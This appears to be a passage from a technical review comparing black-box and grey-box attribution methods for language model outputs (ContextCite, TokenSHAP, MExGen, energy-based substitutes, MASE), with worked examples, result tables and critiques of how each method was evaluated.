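Like Ablation-CAM, deleting one sentence at a time misses duplicated information. Suppose two sentences both give the museum's closing day, and the answer has a probability of 0.9 if at least one of them remains and 0.1 if both are deleted. Deleting either one alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so each gets an importance of zero.

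*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by deleting random sets of sentences. Each test prompt keeps each sentence with a probability of one half. The method computes the probability of the original answer for each prompt, converts it to log-odds and fits a linear model with one weight per sentence. In the museum example, if all four combinations occur equally often, both sentences get a weight of 2.2. The linear model isn't exact, since it predicts a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.1 when both sentences are missing, but it shows that both matter.

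The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets most weights to zero. This lets ContextCite use fewer test prompts than there are sentences. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and 32 test prompts were enough. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and their effects were roughly additive. Cohen-Wang's group found that usually only a few sentences change a statement's probability by a factor of two or more. An answer that drew on 60 sentences would probably need many more test prompts.

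A user can also ask about one statement in a longer answer. The program then scores only that statement's tokens and treats the earlier part of the answer as given.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections of questions and news articles. They compared it with methods based on attention weights, gradients and deleting single sentences, and report that it effectively identified the sentences responsible for an answer. They also report that keeping only the most relevant sentences improved the models' answers on several question-answering benchmarks, and that ContextCite consistently found text that an attacker had planted in the context.

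The ContextCite paper describes its method as applicable to any existing language model. The method doesn't need gradients or activations, but it does need the probability the model assigns to a fixed answer. Anyone can compute this probability for the two models tested in the paper, because both are openly available. A customer whose API returns only text can't use the method unchanged.

### Comparing two texts

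A customer who gets only text can measure how similar each new answer is to the original. Suppose the original answer is "The museum is closed on Mondays", and after a deletion the model writes "The museum is open on Mondays". Five of the six words match, so the cosine similarity of their word counts is 0.83. After another deletion, the model writes "No visits are possible that day". This means much the same as the original but shares no words with it, so its similarity is zero. A customer who relied on word counts would conclude that the second deletion mattered far more, although only the first reversed the answer.

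A natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one text implies or contradicts another, should rank the two deletions in the opposite order. But it might miss a change of tone or length that word counts would pick up. The explanation therefore depends on the measure, and a customer should report which one they used along with the result.

Sampling matters more here than with a fixed answer. If answers to the unedited prompt have an average similarity of 0.85 to each other, a similarity of 0.83 after deleting a sentence is no evidence that the sentence mattered.

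### TokenSHAP

Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, delete tokens or longer pieces of the prompt, first each one in turn and then in random combinations. They compare the words in the answers using TF-IDF, which gives rarer words more weight. A token's importance is the average similarity of the answers when it was present minus the average when it was absent.

TokenSHAP presents its results as estimates of Shapley values, but a difference of averages isn't always a Shapley value. Suppose a model gives its original answer only when three particular words are all present, and its other answers have zero similarity to the original. Each word's Shapley value is 1/3. But the average similarity is 1/4 over the four combinations that include a given word and 0 over the four that don't, so the difference is 1/4. TokenSHAP then rescales its values, which corrects the total in this case,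 but rescaling can't always restore the right proportions.

The number of calls TokenSHAP needs is also a problem. In the paper's tests, adding random combinations to the single deletions improved the estimates only when the program sampled at least 40% of all combinations. That is about 400 calls for a prompt of ten tokens and about 420,000 for a prompt of 20. The paper's pseudocode limits the total to one call per token. The single deletions use all of those calls, so the program samples no random combinations and ranks tokens exactly as deleting them one at a time would.

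To test TokenSHAP, Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts and checked whether these words got lower importance than the original ones. The average difference was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when they asked Llama 3 to rate the words, and 0.017 for importance values chosen at random. Random values should show no difference on average, so about half of TokenSHAP's advantage may come from the test's setup. Horovicz and Goldshmidt claim good results across several language models but don't clearly name the ones they explained.

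### MExGen

MExGen, a framework by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, scores the sentences of a prompt, splits the most important ones into phrases or words, and then scores those. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare six ways of turning an answer into a number. One uses the average log-probability of the original answer's tokens, and the other five use only text.

The algorithm they recommend, C-LIME (different from the C-LIME that Agarwal's group linked to SmoothGrad), fits a linear model as LIME does. It uses about ten test prompts per unit of text and usually deletes at most three units at once, so that the test prompts stay close to the original. An article of 20 sentences takes about 200 calls. If the program then splits three of the sentences into five phrases each, the second round has 32 units and takes about 320 more calls.

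The tests compared C-LIME with PartitionSHAP, the default method for text in the SHAP software package. Each test deleted up to 20% of the tokens in order of importance and measured how far the answer's score fell. Higher numbers are better.

| Task | Model | Score | C-LIME | One unit at a time | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM news summaries | DistilBart | Log-probability | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
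| XSUM news summaries | Flan-UL2 | Text only | 21.3 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | DistilBart | Log-probability | 13.5 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | Flan-UL2 | Text only | 31.7 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD questions | Flan-T5-Large | Log-probability | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

Deleting one unit at a time did nearly as well as C-LIME when log-probabilities were available, but clearly worse when only text was available. A single comparison of two texts may be too noisy. But Flan-UL2, which the researchers called through an API, is also much larger than the other two models, so the table can't show whether noise or model size caused the difference.

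Different measures of similarity also gave different attributions. For models that return only text, the SHAP package measures how likely a second model, built for summarising, is to produce the original answer when given the new one. The cosine similarity between the resulting attributions and those based on log-probabilities was about 0.61 for news summaries and 0.78 for questions. BERTScore, which matches the tokens of two texts by their meaning in context, gave the rankings closest to the log-probability rankings on the summaries.

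Monteiro Paes's group asked 88 machine-learning practitioners which of two explanations better showed how a model had produced a news summary. With C-LIME, 54.5% chose the explanation computed with BERTScore, which needs only the model's output text, and 35.2% chose the one computed with log-probabilities. The group suggests that customers may sometimes lose nothing by having only text. The study is weak evidence for this, because participants could judge only whether an explanation looked right. The group notes that the study measured perception, and it recommends using log-probabilities when they are available.

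People's preferences among explanations also depend on how the text is divided. *CafGa* (Boyle, 2025) let users choose the pieces themselves, and participants found the resulting explanations more useful than those from MExGen and PartitionSHAP.

### Energy-based substitutes

All these methods query the model again for every explanation. Rezaee and colleagues do most of the work in advance by training a substitute on 20,000 prompts and the language model's answers to them. The substitute scores pairs of prompts and answers rather than generating text. The score, called an energy, should be low if the prompt and answer belong together.

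Training compares a true pair with false ones, such as part of a prompt with part of the answer to a different prompt. It minimises

loss = −ln [ exp(−E_true / τ) / (exp(−E_true / τ) + Σ exp(−E_false / τ)) ]

where τ is a setting that controls how sharply the loss separates the energies. With τ = 1, a true pair with an energy of 1 and a single false pair with an energy of 3, the fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If both energies were 2, the loss would be 0.69.

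A second network then learns to choose a few prompt sentences that have low energy with a given sentence of the answer, while the remaining sentences have high energy. Once trained, it explains a new answer without calling the API. Training takes 20,000 calls, and LIME used 1,000 per prompt in the same setting, so the trained network requires fewer calls in total when there are more than 20 prompts to explain. But each substitute that Rezaee's group tested is specific to one model and one kind of task, so a customer who changes either has to collect new answers.

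The explanations were tested on biographies that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B wrote from lists of facts. Each model was run once with only the facts an explanation selected and once with only the others, and each run was scored on how well it preserved a chosen sentence of the biography. If the explanation is good, the first score should be much higher than the second. The table gives the difference for Llama under three measures.

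| Method | NLI | Sentence similarity | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based substitute | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME, scoring only text | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| String matching | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

String matching finds facts whose wording reappears in the biography, without querying the model. It does worse than the substitute under NLI and far better under the other two measures. Rezaee's group prefer NLI because the other measures give higher scores to copied wording. Their concern is reasonable, but much of the model's task is to copy facts from the prompt, so a measure that ignores copying may miss some of the model's behaviour.

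LIME beat the substitute on all three measures for both Llama and Gemma. The substitute's advantage is therefore that it saves calls, but a customer with only a few prompts to explain would make fewer calls with LIME.

The researchers also tested GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model available only through an API, by measuring how well the explanations agreed with importance ratings from other language models. In 75% of cases, the substitute's top sentence was among those that Gemini 2.5 Flash rated highest. However, two systems can agree on which sentences look relevant without either being right about which ones GPT-4o-mini used. The substitute mainly learns which sentences and answers go together, so it might choose a sentence that matches the answer even if the model would have written the same thing from memory. Deleting the sentence and querying the model again would show whether the answer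 depended on it.

### MASE and the embedding layer

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *MASE*, describe their method as model-agnostic and say that it works in black-box settings. To explain a text classifier, the method multiplies each word's embedding by a random factor close to 1 instead of deleting words, feeds the changed embeddings into the network and records the class probability. It then fits a linear model that shows how the probability responds to each word.

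MASE changes word embeddings because words themselves can't change by small amounts. Suppose the embedding of "good" is (0.40, −0.20). Multiplying it by 1.1 gives (0.44, −0.22), which probably isn't the embedding of any word, so no prompt can produce it. MASE needs no gradients and makes few assumptions about the layers above the embeddings, but it does need access to the embedding layer, so it is better described as a grey-box method.

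Each explanation took 1,000 evaluations in the tests. When BERT classified film reviews, masking the ten words MASE ranked highest changed 32.2% of the classifications that had been correct, a larger share than with LIME or plain gradients. On an LSTM, an older kind of network, SHAP did better than MASE on film reviews and worse on news reports. The version of SHAP in the LSTM tests also relies on the network's internals.

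The table compares what the methods need.

| Method | What it changes | Calls per explanation | What the customer must be able to obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Sentences | 32 in the 98-sentence example | The probability of a fixed answer |
| TokenSHAP | Tokens or longer strings | At least one per token | Text |
| MExGen with log-probabilities | Sentences, then phrases or words | About 10 per unit in each round | The probability of a fixed answer |
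| MExGen with text similarity | Sentences, then phrases or words | About 10 per unit in each round | Text |
| Energy-based substitute | Sentences | None, after 20,000 for training | Text |
| MASE | Word embeddings | 1,000 | Access to the embedding layer, and class probabilities |

ContextCite could probably work with text alone if a similarity measure replaced the log-odds, since the rest of the method only fits a linear model to numbers. It might then need more than its current small number of calls, because the new scores would be noisier.

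Deleting text can also confuse a model. If the prompt contains "The museum is closed on Mondays. It also closes early on Sundays", deleting the first sentence leaves "It" without a referent, and the answer may change for that reason alone. Monteiro Paes's group tried replacing words with others that BERT chose to fit the sentence, and found no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement such as an empty string.

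### Does the explanation survive a typing error?

A company that shows users the most important word behind a decision will want that word to stay the same when someone makes a typing error. Zhang and colleagues tested this for text classification. They deleted each word in turn and recorded how much the probability of the predicted label fell, which takes n + 1 queries for a text of n words. Then they altered the text, repeated the procedure and calculated the flip rate, which is the share of cases in which the most important word changed.

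They altered each text in six ways, including swapping letters, deleting words, shuffling words and translating the text into German and back. They applied each alteration at three levels of severity and tested six models on 200 texts from each of three datasets, for a total of 64,800 cases. The models included the encoders BERT and RoBERTa, used here with an output layer for each label, and the decoders Qwen and Llama, which generate text.

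| Model | Parameters | Flip rate | Flip rate when the label stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 0.475 | 0.471 |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 0.465 | 0.465 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 7 billion | 0.147 | 0.125 |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 0.150 | 0.133 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 14 billion | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| Llama-3.1 | 70 billion | 0.083 | 0.075 |

The average flip rate was 0.470 for the encoders and 0.125 for the decoders, a 73% difference. Among the decoders, the largest had a flip rate 44% lower than those with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Deleting words gave flip rates of 0.834 for encoders and 0.198 for decoders, and shuffling words gave 0.692 and 0.221. Replacing words with synonyms and translating the text back and forth had little effect on either group.

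These differences are large, but their cause is unclear. Every decoder in the study is more than 50 times the size of the encoders, and Zhang's group acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of size from that of architecture. A confident model could also look stable because its words tie in importance. If its probability stays at 1.000 whichever word is missing, every word has an importance of zero. The study breaks ties by a fixed rule, such as taking the leftmost word, so it could pick the same position before and after the change. Reporting how often words tied would rule this out, but looking only at cases where the label stayed the same, as the last column does, doesn't.

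Some flips are also correct. If an alteration deletes "terrible" from a bad review, the most important word has to change. A low flip rate is useful for a company that wants consistent explanations, but a stable explanation can still identify the wrong word as most important.

### Asking the model to explain itself

A customer can also ask the model which sentences it used. The reply is more text from the same model, so it may describe a plausible reason rather than the actual one, whereas an attribution based on deletions measures how the answer changed when text was deleted. Rezaee's group asked Llama and Gemma to rate the facts behind the biographies they had written. Under NLI, Llama's ratings scored 0.066, below the energy-based substitute's 0.108, but Gemma's scored 0.289, above the substitute's 0.228 and LIME's 0.250. The Gemma result contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that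 the substitute did better than self-explanations. Under the other two measures, both models' ratings did worse than the substitute. In a revised version of their paper, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) report that MExGen's explanations were more faithful than self-explanations. A self-explanation can still suggest which sentence to delete first, and one more query will show whether the answer depended on that sentence.
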